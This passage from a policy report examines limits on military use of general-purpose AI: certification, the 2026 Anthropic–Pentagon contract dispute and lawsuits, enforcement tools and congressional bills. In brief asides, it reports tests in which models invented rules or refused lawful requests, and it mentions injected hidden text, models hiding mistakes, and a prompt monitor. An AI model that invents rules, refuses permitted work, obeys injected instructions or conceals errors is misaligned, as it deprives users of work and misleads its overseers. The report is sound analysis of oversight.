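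A further step would be to train military copies on secret data. Engadget's *The Defense Department reportedly plans to train AI models* describes a plan to do this in a secure data centre, with the Pentagon as sole owner of the data. Aalok Mehta, who used to lead AI policy work at Google and OpenAI, saw a risk in sharing one such model across the department, where staff have different levels of clearance.

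Start-ups and the US Army's Project Aria aim to build more specialised tools. Smack's co-founder, a former Marine, told Defense One that commercial models can't do the detailed time and distance calculations that a large operation needs. Leading commercial models also depend on distant data centres, which an enemy can cut off or bomb. But an investor in several such start-ups said they mostly adapt openly available models for military use. An adapted model keeps what it learned in its original training, so the tracing problem that Khlaaf and colleagues describe would remain.

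The market also discourages separate military models. On 19 May 2026, Google released Gemini 3.5 Flash to both the public and the Pentagon. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, expects simultaneous release to become normal and sees it as a reason for suppliers to reconsider keeping separate military products. If a separate model reached officers a year late, they would be tempted to use the civilian one.

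Separation could even reduce oversight in Europe, since the AI Act exempts a model built exclusively for armies.

### Certifying a model for one use

Another option is to approve a model only for a particular task. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, argue that engineers have long treated dangerous systems this way, by specifying what a system is for and then showing that its risk stays below a level society has accepted. Chauncey Starr, a pioneer of risk analysis, proposed an upper limit for nuclear power of about 100 deaths a year per million people. Nobody has agreed on a comparable limit for AI that recommends targets, and a general-purpose model has no specified use to test against.

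Khlaaf and Myers West also reject average human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. Rejecting this comparison seems too strict for target lists, where the realistic alternative is a list from overworked analysts. Comparing AI with people would still be useful if it measured both the number and severity of mistakes.

Two sets of tests from 2026 could form part of such a certificate. *ARMOR 2025* found that some models invented rules to justify an action and others refused lawful requests. It called it premature to use general-purpose models for military decision support without extra controls. *WARBENCH* (2026) tested models on 136 military scenarios and recommended strict standards for buying them. It also found that heavy compression, which lets a model run on a small computer, could cause catastrophic failures. A certificate for a model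 in a data centre would therefore not cover a compressed copy in a truck.

In the example, the army might get a certificate for summarising footage in one region but not for ranking targets. The student would need no certificate, but the company would still have to test whether the model helps with chemical weapons.

The amount of testing would rise quickly. If an army used one model for three tasks in five regions, and the supplier updated it four times a year, retesting every combination after each update would take 60 rounds a year. The Fortune commentary favors continuous checks in real use over a single certificate. Continuous checks would suit frequent updates better, but in a war they could reveal a fault only after a strike. A reasonable compromise would be full tests before first use and after major changes, with lighter checks in between. Someone outside the unit would also have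 to make sure that officers whose model was certified only for summaries did not start using it to choose targets.

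## Who enforces a limit once a general-purpose model is in military hands?

The military mostly enforces the limit itself. A company can write a limit into its contract, but once its model runs on a classified network, the company usually can't see what officers ask the model or stop them. The best evidence comes from the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon, because the lawsuits put emails, memos and sworn statements on the public record.

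### The contracts of 2025

American defence and intelligence agencies began using Claude in 2024. From March 2025 the Pentagon used Claude Gov, a set of models for national security customers, through Anthropic's partners' platforms. In July the Pentagon's AI office gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. Judge Rita Lin set out this history in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). The law firm Goodwin (2026) describes the deal as an "other transaction" agreement for prototypes, a flexible arrangement outside the usual purchasing rules.

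The partners had to accept a usage policy that was looser than the public one. It allowed analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and some intelligence collection, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The Pentagon doesn't seem to have objected at first. It gave Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance while the policy was in force, after 18 months of vetting.

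Neither prohibition ruled out the targeting work that Claude reportedly did in Iran, since people still approved the targets.

### "Any lawful use"

In autumn 2025 Anthropic and the Pentagon discussed adding Claude to the GenAI.mil platform. The Pentagon wanted Anthropic to drop every restriction and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic dropped most of its restrictions but kept those two.

The demand became general policy on 9 January 2026, when Hegseth signed an AI strategy for the Department of War (2026), the administration's name for the Department of Defense. The strategy requires the department to use models "free from usage policy constraints that may limit lawful military applications", according to a passage quoted in R Street Institute's *Tech leader*. Officials had 180 days to put "any lawful use" wording into every contract for AI services.

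Under such a clause, the supplier can't add its own limits. Defense One (2026) takes the clause to mean that a use of AI only has to meet the legal standard that applies to any use of force. That standard still excludes a great deal. For example, bombing a hospital full of patients is normally a war crime, whatever software the planners use. But a use can be lawful even if nobody has tested whether the model can do it well.

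The clause also changes negotiations. Tillipman, quoted by WashingtonExec (2026), warned contractors that oversight "becomes something the government must justify adding". A contracting officer who wanted monthly reports on a model's performance would have to argue for them.

What counts as lawful can also change during a contract. Directive 3000.09 is department policy rather than a statute, so a use that breaks it may not be unlawful, and the department can rewrite the directive without asking any supplier.

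### How the talks broke down

Between 4 December 2025 and 4 March 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, exchanged draft contract wording by email with Emil Michael, the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering. The emails were polite, and Amodei repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier if the two sides couldn't agree.

They met Hegseth on 24 February. According to an undisputed account by Anthropic's head of policy, Hegseth praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and called the company's concerns understandable. He then gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk and cut it off from government work. He might instead use the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the government compel companies to supply what it needs for national defence. The two threats were hard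 to reconcile, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that the government could not do without it.

Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology, and about an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could "conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic". Read literally, this would have barred a caterer on an army base from paying for Claude to plan menus. Anthropic replied that Hegseth had no authority to impose such a ban, and the government later conceded in court that no statute supported it.

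The Pentagon's formal designation of the company as a security risk on 3 March was narrower. Amodei (2026), in *Where things stand with the Department of War*, told customers that it affected the use of Claude only as a direct part of Pentagon contracts. On 4 March, Michael wrote to Amodei in an email about the contract that "we are very close here".

### Two labels, two courts

The Pentagon relied on two statutes, so Anthropic sued in two courts on 9 March. Section 3252 of the military code comes from a law Congress passed to keep sabotaged parts out of sensitive military computer systems. Section 4713 comes from a 2018 law on government supply chains. Challenges under that law go straight to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington (Hickey, 2026, *Anthropic Challenges the Pentagon's Supply Chain Risk Determination*).

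| Date in 2026 | Court | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| 26 March | District court in San Francisco | Suspended the orders by Trump and Hegseth and the section 3252 label |
| 8 April | D.C. Circuit | Refused to suspend the section 4713 label |
| 27 August | District court in San Francisco | Ruled for Anthropic on most claims and cancelled the section 3252 label |
| 25 September | D.C. Circuit | Upheld the section 4713 label by two votes to one |

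In August, Lin found that the government had violated the First Amendment by punishing Anthropic for criticising it. The Pentagon's whole justification was a four-page memo in which Michael complained, among other things, of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Lin also held that section 3252 is aimed at covert sabotage by an adversary, not at a supplier that openly insists on contract terms. The Pentagon's rules required a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while negotiating with Anthropic. Lin left the Pentagon free to buy its AI elsewhere.

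The D.C. Circuit deferred more to the government. In April it weighed "a relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against having judges manage how the military obtains AI during a war, according to MeriTalk. In September, Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department had sufficient grounds to see a security risk in keeping Claude in its systems, according to Press Rundown's summary of the opinion, *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon's supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented.

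The courts also disagreed about why the government acted. Lin thought it was reacting to Anthropic's public criticism. The D.C. Circuit attributed the label it reviewed to the company's refusal of contract terms, according to Reason's *Anthropic's "Supply Chain Risk" Designation Stemmed from Its Refusing to Agree* (2026). The difference matters because the government may generally turn down a supplier over its terms but may not punish one for its opinions. Lin's reading seems right for the February orders, in which Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" and Hegseth accused it of arrogance. The appeals court's reading is easier to defend on the narrower question of whether a military must keep using software from a company it says it can't trust.

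On 13 October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. In its petition, Anthropic objects that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (Bot Mutiny, 2026). In *Why Anthropic Is Asking for a Rehearing En Banc*, Frazier (2026) criticises the judges for relying on a dictionary when Congress's own words describe different threats. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably agree to rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

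The court does not appear to have ruled by early December. The section 3252 label is therefore void while the section 4713 label stands, and contractors can't use Claude on Pentagon work. According to Klare, many other government agencies were still using Claude after the White House's June memorandum.

### The Pentagon's case

The Pentagon's main argument is that elected officials, whom courts can hold to the law, should decide how the military uses a model, rather than Anthropic's unelected executives. Hegseth accused them of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions" of the military. This argument doesn't depend on whether Anthropic's two limits are sensible. Another supplier might forbid the use of its model to defend a particular ally, and commanders would then have to plan around several companies' terms of service.

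The department also said it already respected both limits. Its spokesman, Sean Parnell, said in February that it had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which he called illegal, or in autonomous weapons without human involvement. If so, Anthropic's wording would add little except the risk of a dispute during an emergency.

Michael's sworn statement describes how that might happen. According to him, Anthropic's leaders said at a meeting on 4 December that officials would have to call the company in real time for permission to exceed one of its limits. A crew with a minute to stop a missile wouldn't have time to call. Thayer (2026) makes a similar point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, written for the America First Policy Institute, a think tank aligned with Trump. He argues that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty a commander faces when an essential supplier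 "reserves control over lawful military uses".

A careful government that doesn't want to conduct mass surveillance or autonomous warfare could still refuse to sign a promise not to, if the wording is vague. "Mass surveillance" might cover a search of phone records for a foreign spy's contacts, and "autonomous warfare" might cover a defensive gun like the Phalanx.

### Anthropic's case

Anthropic argues that Claude isn't reliable enough to choose and attack targets by itself. Amodei told Michael that the proposed limits came from knowing "how these particular models behave", not from second-guessing the military's expertise. A supplier knows things about its model that a buyer doesn't, and setting limits on that basis is no more interference than a crane maker's load rating. In the *ARMOR 2025* tests, some models invented rules to justify an action, which supports this caution.

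The reliability argument gets weaker as models improve, so a contract based on it should specify what test results would be enough to lift the limit. Amodei said that Anthropic had offered to work with the department on making such systems more reliable.

The argument about surveillance is different because better models make the problem worse. Amodei told the Pentagon that AI allows kinds of domestic surveillance that lawmakers did not consider when they wrote today's rules. For example, American agencies have bought phone location records from data brokers without a warrant. Analysts reading such records themselves could follow only a few people, but a model could use them to work out where each of a million people sleeps, worships and sees a doctor. An any-lawful-use clause allows this if every step is legal.

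This is the stronger of Anthropic's arguments, because it concerns something the Pentagon's promise to obey the law doesn't cover. But it is a reason for Congress to change the law, and the Pentagon can fairly ask why a company should fill the gap in the meantime. Anthropic answers that it only declined to sell its product for two purposes, and that the Pentagon could buy a different one. That answer was less convincing in early March, when Claude was reportedly the only AI system in the Pentagon's classified cloud (The Decoder, *Anthropic officially deemed supply chain risk, CEO Amodei announces legal challenge*).

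### What other suppliers accepted

Hegseth told Anthropic that other suppliers had never raised the same concerns. Three of those suppliers agreed to terms of their own in 2026, though the full contracts are not public.

| Supplier | Uses allowed | Stated limits | Reported means of enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, before the dispute | Those its usage policy permitted | No lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans | Contract |
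| OpenAI | All lawful uses | No mass domestic surveillance, and no directing of autonomous weapons where law or policy requires human control | Contract, cloud-only deployment, its own safety systems, cleared staff |
| Google | All lawful uses | A statement that its AI is not intended for domestic mass surveillance, or for autonomous weapons without appropriate human oversight | No right to veto lawful operations |
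| xAI | All lawful uses | None reported | None reported |

OpenAI announced its deal within hours of Anthropic's exclusion. It said the contract referred to the surveillance and weapons rules in force at the time, so relaxing those rules later would not weaken the contract. Within days, after criticism, it added wording against the intentional surveillance of Americans. Amodei, who was not a neutral judge because he led a competitor, reportedly dismissed OpenAI's safety layer as "safety theater" in a leaked internal memo.

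OpenAI's limit on weapons resembles Anthropic's but is looser. It applies only where law or policy already requires human control, and Directive 3000.09 requires human judgment but doesn't require a person to approve each attack. A drone approved by three senior officials could arguably use OpenAI's model to pick its targets. Anthropic's policy would have prohibited that use even with the officials' approval.

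The Information, a technology news site, reported Google's terms in April. Their statement about intended uses could embarrass the Pentagon if the Pentagon ignored it, but it is hard to see how Google could enforce it. Reports in February that xAI had accepted all lawful uses mentioned no exceptions. Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* describes a plan to put Grok, xAI's model, on classified and unclassified networks.

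Suppliers now have less room to ask for limits beyond existing law. NSPM-11, the June memorandum, orders agencies to end contracts with AI companies that want to limit how the government uses their products, according to Crowell's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement* (2026). Limits that only repeat existing law may survive, because they add no new restrictions on the government.

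### What a supplier can see on a classified network

Anthropic could see almost nothing once a model was in military hands. According to its evidence, which the government did not dispute, Anthropic handed each new model to the Pentagon or a main contractor. The Pentagon and the cloud companies then tested it with prompts resembling real tasks and decided whether to approve it. After that, Anthropic could not read the prompts, change the model or shut it down. To update Claude, it had to train a replacement, which went through the same tests.

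Claude Gov has a monitor that gives prompts a risk score. But Anthropic can't see the scores, and the monitor can't block an answer.

A supplier whose model is in military hands depends on what customers and partners choose to tell it. Michael complained that an Anthropic executive had questioned the use of Claude in an operation, but the executive had raised the question with a software vendor and did nothing to stop the work. Amodei later told the department that the company had no objection.

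This lack of access helped Anthropic in court, even though it made the company's limits almost impossible to enforce. Michael had warned that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a battle. Once the evidence showed that it couldn't, the government argued instead that the company might hide something in a future model. A supplier that could read prompts and cut off service would be able to enforce its limits, but it would also come much closer to posing the danger Michael described. The Pentagon has good reason to refuse any supplier such access, because an enemy who broke into the company's systems could use it too.

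### Five ways to enforce a limit

| Tool | What it can do | Where it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Contract wording | Lets the supplier object, sue or leave | The supplier may never learn of a breach |
| Refusals trained into the model | Stop some requests without anyone watching | The model can't see the purpose or scale of the work |
| Cloud-only deployment | Keeps the model off weapons that work without a data link | A model in a data centre can still choose targets |
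| Supplier's staff on site | Can notice a new use and question it | They see little, and secrecy rules limit what they can report |
| Audit | Can find patterns across many users | It usually comes after the harm |

Suppose military analysts used Claude to process the location records of 50,000 Americans. That would probably have breached the old usage policy, but Anthropic would have found out only if someone told it, and telling it might have been a crime. The contract would also often have been indirect, because Anthropic's partners were the ones who had agreed to the policy.

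A trained refusal works even if no one reports the misuse. It works best when the danger is clear from the request itself, as with instructions for making nerve agent. But the analysts could ask about one person at a time, and each request would look like an ordinary investigation. A model asked to choose between two vehicles also can't tell whether an officer will check its answer before a drone fires. Refusals also block legitimate work. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. Military buyers would need to know about every refusal in advance, because an undisclosed one is the kind of hidden change that Michael feared.

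Cloud-only deployment means that the model runs in a data centre and not on the weapon. This rules out a drone like the V2U, which reportedly attacks with no radio link, but not a drone that stays connected, or software in the data centre that sends coordinates to an ordinary missile. It also doesn't guarantee that the supplier can see how the model is used. Claude already ran in a classified cloud, and Anthropic still couldn't see what it was used for. Cloud hosting helps a supplier only if the supplier also controls the filters or the records of use.

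A company's on-site staff can talk to users and see what they are building, but they can't read every prompt. If 100,000 people each sent ten prompts a day, twenty employees each checking one a minute for eight hours would read about 1% of them. The Pentagon would also decide which rooms the staff could enter, and a company hoping to renew its contract has a reason not to want bad news from them.

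An audit is the most promising tool against mass surveillance, because 50,000 searches stand out in a log even if each one looks innocent. The auditor could be a government inspector with the right clearance, so the supplier would not need access to secrets. The risk scores that Claude Gov already records would be a useful place to start. But an auditor first has to know which systems exist. *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026), from the congressional watchdog GAO, notes that the Defense Department, unlike most agencies, does not have to publish an inventory of its AI uses. For its review, GAO worked from a classified list of more than 200 AI activities. It also found that the department did not systematically collect lessons from its AI purchases, such as which contract terms on testing worked well.

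Audits are much less useful for autonomous weapons, because a single mistake can kill people before anyone reviews the log. Testing the model before use and limiting what it can connect to matter more there, and the Pentagon controls both.

### Why a contract is a weak place for the limit

A limit in a supplier's contract covers only that supplier's model. If the Pentagon gives Grok a surveillance task that Anthropic prohibits, Anthropic's prohibition doesn't apply. But a Defense Department rule like Directive 3000.09 binds the department whichever model it buys.

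The maker of a specialised product can build the limit into its design. A company that makes a drone for photographing bridges can leave out a bomb release. Anthropic could hardly leave out its model's ability to analyse people's movements, because the same skill helps with bus timetables and medical records. It had to sell the model with that ability and use written terms to prohibit some uses, though it couldn't watch the customer's work.

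Competition weakens the limit further. Anthropic had some leverage while the Pentagon had no other model in its classified cloud, but it lost most of that once rivals accepted broader terms. If every leading supplier insisted on the same two limits, the Pentagon would find them much harder to refuse, but it would also have a better case that a few private companies were making military policy.

Suppliers have also seen that refusing can be expensive. Anthropic told the court that the measures against it could reduce its 2026 revenue by "multiple billions of dollars", many times the value of its $200 million agreement. Trade associations of government contractors told Lin that their members feared similar treatment. The August ruling gives contractors some protection if they criticise the government publicly, but under the D.C. Circuit's September ruling, they can still receive a supply chain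 label for refusing the government's terms.

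## What limits has the US Congress considered for military AI?

Congress has considered banning a few military uses of AI, requiring senior approval for others, and turning the Pentagon's human judgment standard into law. Democratic senators introduced five bills in 2026 that contain most of these ideas. In June, the Senate Armed Services Committee included many of these ideas in its draft of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA) for fiscal year 2027. Negotiators released a compromise version of the act on 8 December, but it does not appear to have passed by 9 December.

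### Five bills

Senator Elissa Slotkin of Michigan introduced the AI Guardrails Act on 17 March, less than three weeks after President Trump told agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology. The bill's three bans would apply from development and testing through deployment, according to her office's *Slotkin Legislation Puts Common-sense Guardrails on DOD AI Use* (2026).

Senators proposed the other four bills between 2 and 8 June, around the time the committee was working on its draft. Kirsten Gillibrand of New York proposed the *Secure and Accountable Military AI Act of 2026*. Mark Kelly of Arizona introduced the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, which he developed with Representative Suhas Subramanyam of Virginia. Adam Schiff of California wrote the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act. Chris Coons of Delaware and Jack Reed of Rhode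 Island, the committee's senior Democrat, proposed the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*.

| Bill | What it covers | Main duty | Exceptions | Checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slotkin | Autonomous weapons that kill, domestic mass surveillance, nuclear launch | A person must authorise lethal strikes; AI may not do the other two | None in the office's announcement | None in the office's announcement |
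| Gillibrand | "High-consequence" uses, including target recommendation | Written approval from an under secretary, the Vice Chairman or someone more senior | In extraordinary circumstances, notice to Congress can follow deployment | Notice to Congress, logs, monitoring |
| Schiff (HALO Act) | Weapon systems that use AI to recommend or engage targets | Review by three senior officials at two stages, and a named commander for each engagement | Many semi-autonomous and defensive weapons skip the review | Records of target choices, incident repository |
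| Kelly-Subramanyam | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities | Designs that let people understand, supervise and stop the system | Some duties apply only "when appropriate given system design" | Certification by the Pentagon's test director, incident repository |
| Coons-Reed | Autonomous weapons and AI capabilities | Review by one under secretary before prototyping and again before fielding | Ten classes of system, and a waiver for updated legal reviews | Tests, yearly report to Congress |

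The HALO Act and the Coons-Reed bill copy long passages of Directive 3000.09 almost word for word. Where they differ from the directive, a few words can change which tier a system falls into.

### Which systems count

The HALO Act would widen the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon by changing "select and engage" to "identify, select, or engage". A missile that recognises tanks but waits for an officer to choose one is semi-autonomous under the Pentagon's directive, but the Act would class it as autonomous because it identifies targets.

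The bill also lists identifying potential targets among the things a semi-autonomous weapon may do, so the missile seems to fit both definitions. But the bill exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior review only if it can't also function as an autonomous one. Read literally, any weapon that identifies targets by itself would lose the exemption. Schiff probably didn't mean to require three of the Pentagon's top officials to review every such missile, and changing "or" back to "and" would fix the problem.

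More usefully, the bill's design rules apply to weapon systems that use AI to "create, generate, prioritize, recommend, or engage targets". A named commander would be accountable for each engagement or class of engagements, however much the AI had contributed. The system would have to record how it chose targets and show operators the quality of its data. A warning about data quality might have helped at Minab. But the rules apply only to weapon systems, and the Pentagon could still argue that Maven is not a weapon system because it does not fire anything.

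Gillibrand's bill avoids this argument by keeping the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon but regulating a broader list of high-consequence uses. The list includes autonomous weapons, cyber operations that affect other people's networks, and "intelligence fusion or target recommendation for lethal operations." Maven would almost certainly be on it whether or not it is a weapon. Before troops used a system for any listed use in an operation, a senior official would have to confirm in writing that it had gone through realistic tests and a legal review, that its makers had documented how it fails, and that operators could override it.

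The Pentagon would normally have to notify Congress 15 days before it first deployed a new category of high-consequence AI. Because the notice covers the whole category, a second targeting program might not need another notice, though it would still need its own approval.

The Coons-Reed bill looks even broader because it requires a review of "any" AI capability, but its exceptions may exclude much of what that covers. They include "autonomous or semi-autonomous systems that are not weapon systems", so a lawyer could argue either that Maven needs review because it is an AI capability or that it is exempt because it is not a weapon system.

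Coons and Reed also sort systems into two levels of risk. A weapon goes in the upper level if a failure would pose a moderate or high risk to people. Other AI goes there if it uses protected personal or medical records, or if a failure would severely affect its mission. The test for other AI doesn't mention danger to civilians. A program that ranks targets would probably still qualify, since a bad ranking would ruin its mission, but a payroll program might qualify too. The requirements for the two levels are similar. The reviews apply to both, and the main extra duty in the upper level is a privacy assessment for AI.

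### How much a person must do

Slotkin's office wants people to authorise "when and how" autonomous lethal weapons are fired. Its announcement could mean that a person must authorise each target, or only the launch. The difference affects a loitering munition that searches for one model of tank and attacks the first it finds. An officer who launches it into a particular valley at 2 p.m. has arguably authorised when and how it is fired, even though the munition picks the tank. If a person must authorise each target, the munition would be illegal.

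Kelly's bill requires "ultimate human responsibility", meaning that a commander or operator can understand the weapon's situation, step in or stop it, and make sure its use is lawful. However, the duties to allow supervision, intervention and manual control apply only "when appropriate given system design". A company could avoid these duties by building a munition without a radio link and then arguing that supervision was not appropriate for that design. There is a reason for the flexibility, since nobody can usefully supervise a missile that flies for ten seconds. A better rule would require the company to show why the weapon couldn't have a link.

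The HALO Act gives the commander "ultimate discretion, judgment, and control over the use of force". It would also bring back the 2012 directive's rule that an uncrewed weapon must not pick new targets after losing its radio link. The rule refers to types of target as well as individual ones, so a munition that lost its link could perhaps keep searching for the model of tank its operator had chosen, but it couldn't switch to trucks.

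The Coons-Reed bill would ban lethal force by autonomous weapons without "appropriate levels of human judgment", a phrase from the directive. It would allow an exception for a weapon that nobody continuously monitors if the Secretary of Defense found, after a review, that the weapon was safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives. The department would then notify the congressional defence committees and wait 30 days to see whether any of them objected.

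This exception conflicts with the view of Slotkin's office that some decisions belong to people no matter how well machines perform. If an unsupervised gun hit fewer friendly aircraft than a supervised one, Coons and Reed would let the Pentagon choose the unsupervised gun. That is reasonable for a gun that shoots down missiles, but more troubling for a weapon that targets people, because whether it is "safer" depends on whose deaths the Pentagon counts. The committee veto is also legally doubtful, because in 1983 the Supreme Court struck down a law that let a single chamber of Congress overrule an executive decision.

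### Confirming a target without AI

A stricter proposal would require commanders to confirm an AI-suggested target with information obtained without AI. If image-recognition software labels a building as a missile store and a language model repeats the label in a summary, the commander still has only one source, even though the label appears twice. A scout's report, or an analyst's own look at a recent photograph, would be a second source.

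"Without AI" would be hard to define, because software now finds objects in video and summarises documents before anyone reads them. Independent information can also be wrong. At Minab, the faulty record reportedly came from people, so an officer who checked an AI suggestion against it would have found they agreed. The rule would work better if the second source also had to be recent.

Checking each target for half an hour would not necessarily require a large staff. The Iran campaign averaged about 340 targets a day, so the checks would take about 170 hours a day, or about 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts. The first day's 1,000 targets would have needed about 63 analysts, but staff could have checked many of those before the war began.

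The HALO Act has a weaker version of this safeguard. Testers "may" examine whether operators have enough time to exercise judgment and can reject a recommendation. Changing "may" to "shall" would require testers to do so.

### Nuclear weapons and surveillance

The nuclear bans differ in how early in a decision they apply. The Coons-Reed bill would ban AI only from "the decision to initiate the launch". The HALO Act repeats the wider 2022 promise and would forbid removing people from actions critical to informing and executing the President's decisions, which should include early warning. Kelly's bill has no nuclear clause. Gillibrand's would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, according to Liang. Software that matched warheads to mobile launchers would therefore be legal under the Coons-Reed bill and, if people stayed involved, under the HALO Act, but illegal under Gillibrand's bill.

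The HALO Act also bans using AI with the "intent, purpose, or outcome" of doing something forbidden. The Biden administration's 2024 framework covered only intent and purpose. Adding "outcome" closes that loophole, but it also means an agency could break the law by accident.

The HALO Act would forbid the Pentagon from using AI to track or infer the location of anyone in the United States, including with data bought from brokers, unless a court or the law authorised it. This would close most of the gap that Amodei described to the Pentagon, but it is so broad that it might cover software that predicts when a truck driver will reach a base in Texas. A ban on using AI to read people's emotions has a similar problem, because it covers AI "including the support of the health of consenting personnel", which seems to have been meant as an exception.

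The Coons-Reed bill requires a warrant to monitor people in the United States, but exempts "activities conducted in accordance with applicable provisions of law". If buying phone records is legal, the exemption seems to let analysts run them through a model without a warrant. The warrant requirement would then restrict little more than a clause allowing any lawful use.

### The Senate committee's draft

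The committee based its draft mostly on the Coons-Reed bill but also used substantial parts of Kelly's, as Liang describes. The draft would write the human judgment standard and the directive's review process into law. Operators would have to be able to supervise a system, stop it and take manual control if it failed. The system would also have to give them enough data to monitor it and keep records of how it selected targets.

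The Pentagon could then no longer drop the standard by rewriting its directive. Suppliers' agreements to "any lawful use" would also no longer permit using a model in a weapon that left no room for human judgment, because that use would be unlawful. A law could therefore subject every supplier's models to part of the limit that Anthropic wanted.

The draft would also set up a repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. If an analyst sees that software has labelled an ambulance as a missile truck and rejects the target, the mistake might never reach the people who maintain the software, because nobody was hurt. Ten similar reports from different units would reveal a fault. In Kelly's bill, the repository covers bad target choices even if nobody fired, and the Pentagon would model it on the systems that airlines and pilots use to report safety problems. Operators could also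 raise concerns without fear of reprisal.

The draft prohibits AI from making any "decision to initiate the launch or detonation of a nuclear weapon" but does not ban AI from nuclear targeting. Liang finds its protections against domestic surveillance less specific than those in the other Democratic proposals. The draft also urges the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of autonomy and AI, and would create a new command for robotic and autonomous systems. This support for autonomous systems probably helps explain why the committee's Republican majority accepted the rules.

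The House was working on its own version. A subcommittee draft described by the House Armed Services Committee included AI incident reporting, an update to the autonomy policy, and a framework for deploying new models rapidly. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *NDAA Letter to SASC and HASC AI and Autonomous Weapons* (2026) urged both committees to guarantee that service members have the final say over lethal autonomous weapons. It cited Vice President Vance's call to keep life-and-death decisions in human hands. The group reported that 75% of Americans it polled wanted meaningful human judgment in decisions about lethal force. The poll shows strong support for a principle that all five bills accept, though they differ over what satisfies it.

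### The December compromise

The House passed its bill on 22 July. Negotiators combined it with the Senate committee's draft, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published the result on 8 December. Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that the two chambers released versions that day and still had differences to settle. The compromise authorises $1.141 trillion and sets no limits on the war with Iran, according to The Defense Post's *Final $1.14 Trillion US Defense Bill Leaves Out Iran War Limits* (2026).

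The House text, the *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027*, includes standards for autonomous defences against small drones and requirements for autonomy in uncrewed ships. Early reports on the deal do not appear to confirm whether negotiators kept, changed or dropped the Senate committee's rules on human judgment, nuclear launch and incident reporting. Negotiators often cut or soften provisions that only one chamber wanted. The human judgment standard remains a department policy until Congress passes an act that contains it and the President signs it.

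### Rules on models

Congress has also written rules for the Pentagon based on the AI model rather than its use. The defence act for fiscal year 2026, which became law on 18 December 2025, requires a standard way to assess the AI models the department already uses and guidelines for buying new ones. It also creates an AI Futures Steering Committee of senior officials to make policy on the most advanced AI, according to the Institute for Law & AI.

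One assessment can serve many users. For example, a finding that hidden text in a document can make a model ignore its instructions matters to both a clerk who orders spare parts and an officer who ranks targets. But the assessment can't replace testing the model on each task.

In October 2026, a bipartisan group of senators proposed a bill that would go further by directing the Secretary of Defense to create reporting requirements and voluntary guidance for large AI contractors (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD to expand its oversight*). Reporting helps most when a supplier learns something after the sale. For example, if a company discovers that its model sometimes hides its mistakes, every office using the model needs to know, whatever it uses the model for. The guidance will matter less if suppliers can ignore it.

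Gillibrand's bill combines both approaches. Besides its list of uses, it defines "covered incidents" involving AI models and systems, including the theft of weights, tampering with training data, and deceptive behaviour that the Pentagon didn't already know about. The Secretary would decide which models count as frontier models, based on their scale, capability, use or potential for misuse. This avoids a compute threshold that goes out of date, but it lets the department choose which of its suppliers the rules cover.

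### Waivers

The Coons-Reed bill lets the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering waive an updated legal review for a system deployed "in response to real-world conflict". Critics of waivers object that officials will use them when the rules matter most. This waiver could have that effect, since weapons kill people mainly in conflict. The clause also allows officials to "temporarily" waive the review "for longer than one year", with no upper limit. The drafters may have meant "no longer than one year", which would make one year the maximum.

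Defenders of waivers reply that nobody can foresee every emergency. If an enemy suddenly sends thousands of cheap drones at a base, commanders may need a new defence within days. A rule without a waiver could also tempt officials to falsely classify a weapon as exempt, whereas a waiver leaves a record. The fiscal 2026 defence act requires notices to Congress about waivers of the directive to give the reason and duration, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*. Lawfare reports that Congress also gained more access to the department's legal analysis of autonomous weapons.

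Comparing the bills supports the defenders in one respect, since an open waiver is better than the wording of Kelly's bill. That bill has no waiver, but its phrase "when appropriate given system design" can excuse a weapon from the same duties without a signature, an end date or a notice to Congress. Gillibrand's exception is safer than either because it affects only the timing of notice to Congress. Under extraordinary circumstances, the Pentagon could deploy a system first and notify Congress within 48 hours, but a senior official would still have to approve the system beforehand.

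### Enforcement

The consequences for an official who ignored these rules are much less clear. Kelly's bill contains no penalty and doesn't give injured people a right to sue. Congress could hold hearings or cut funding, but only if it learned of the violation, and much of the information would reach it in classified briefings.

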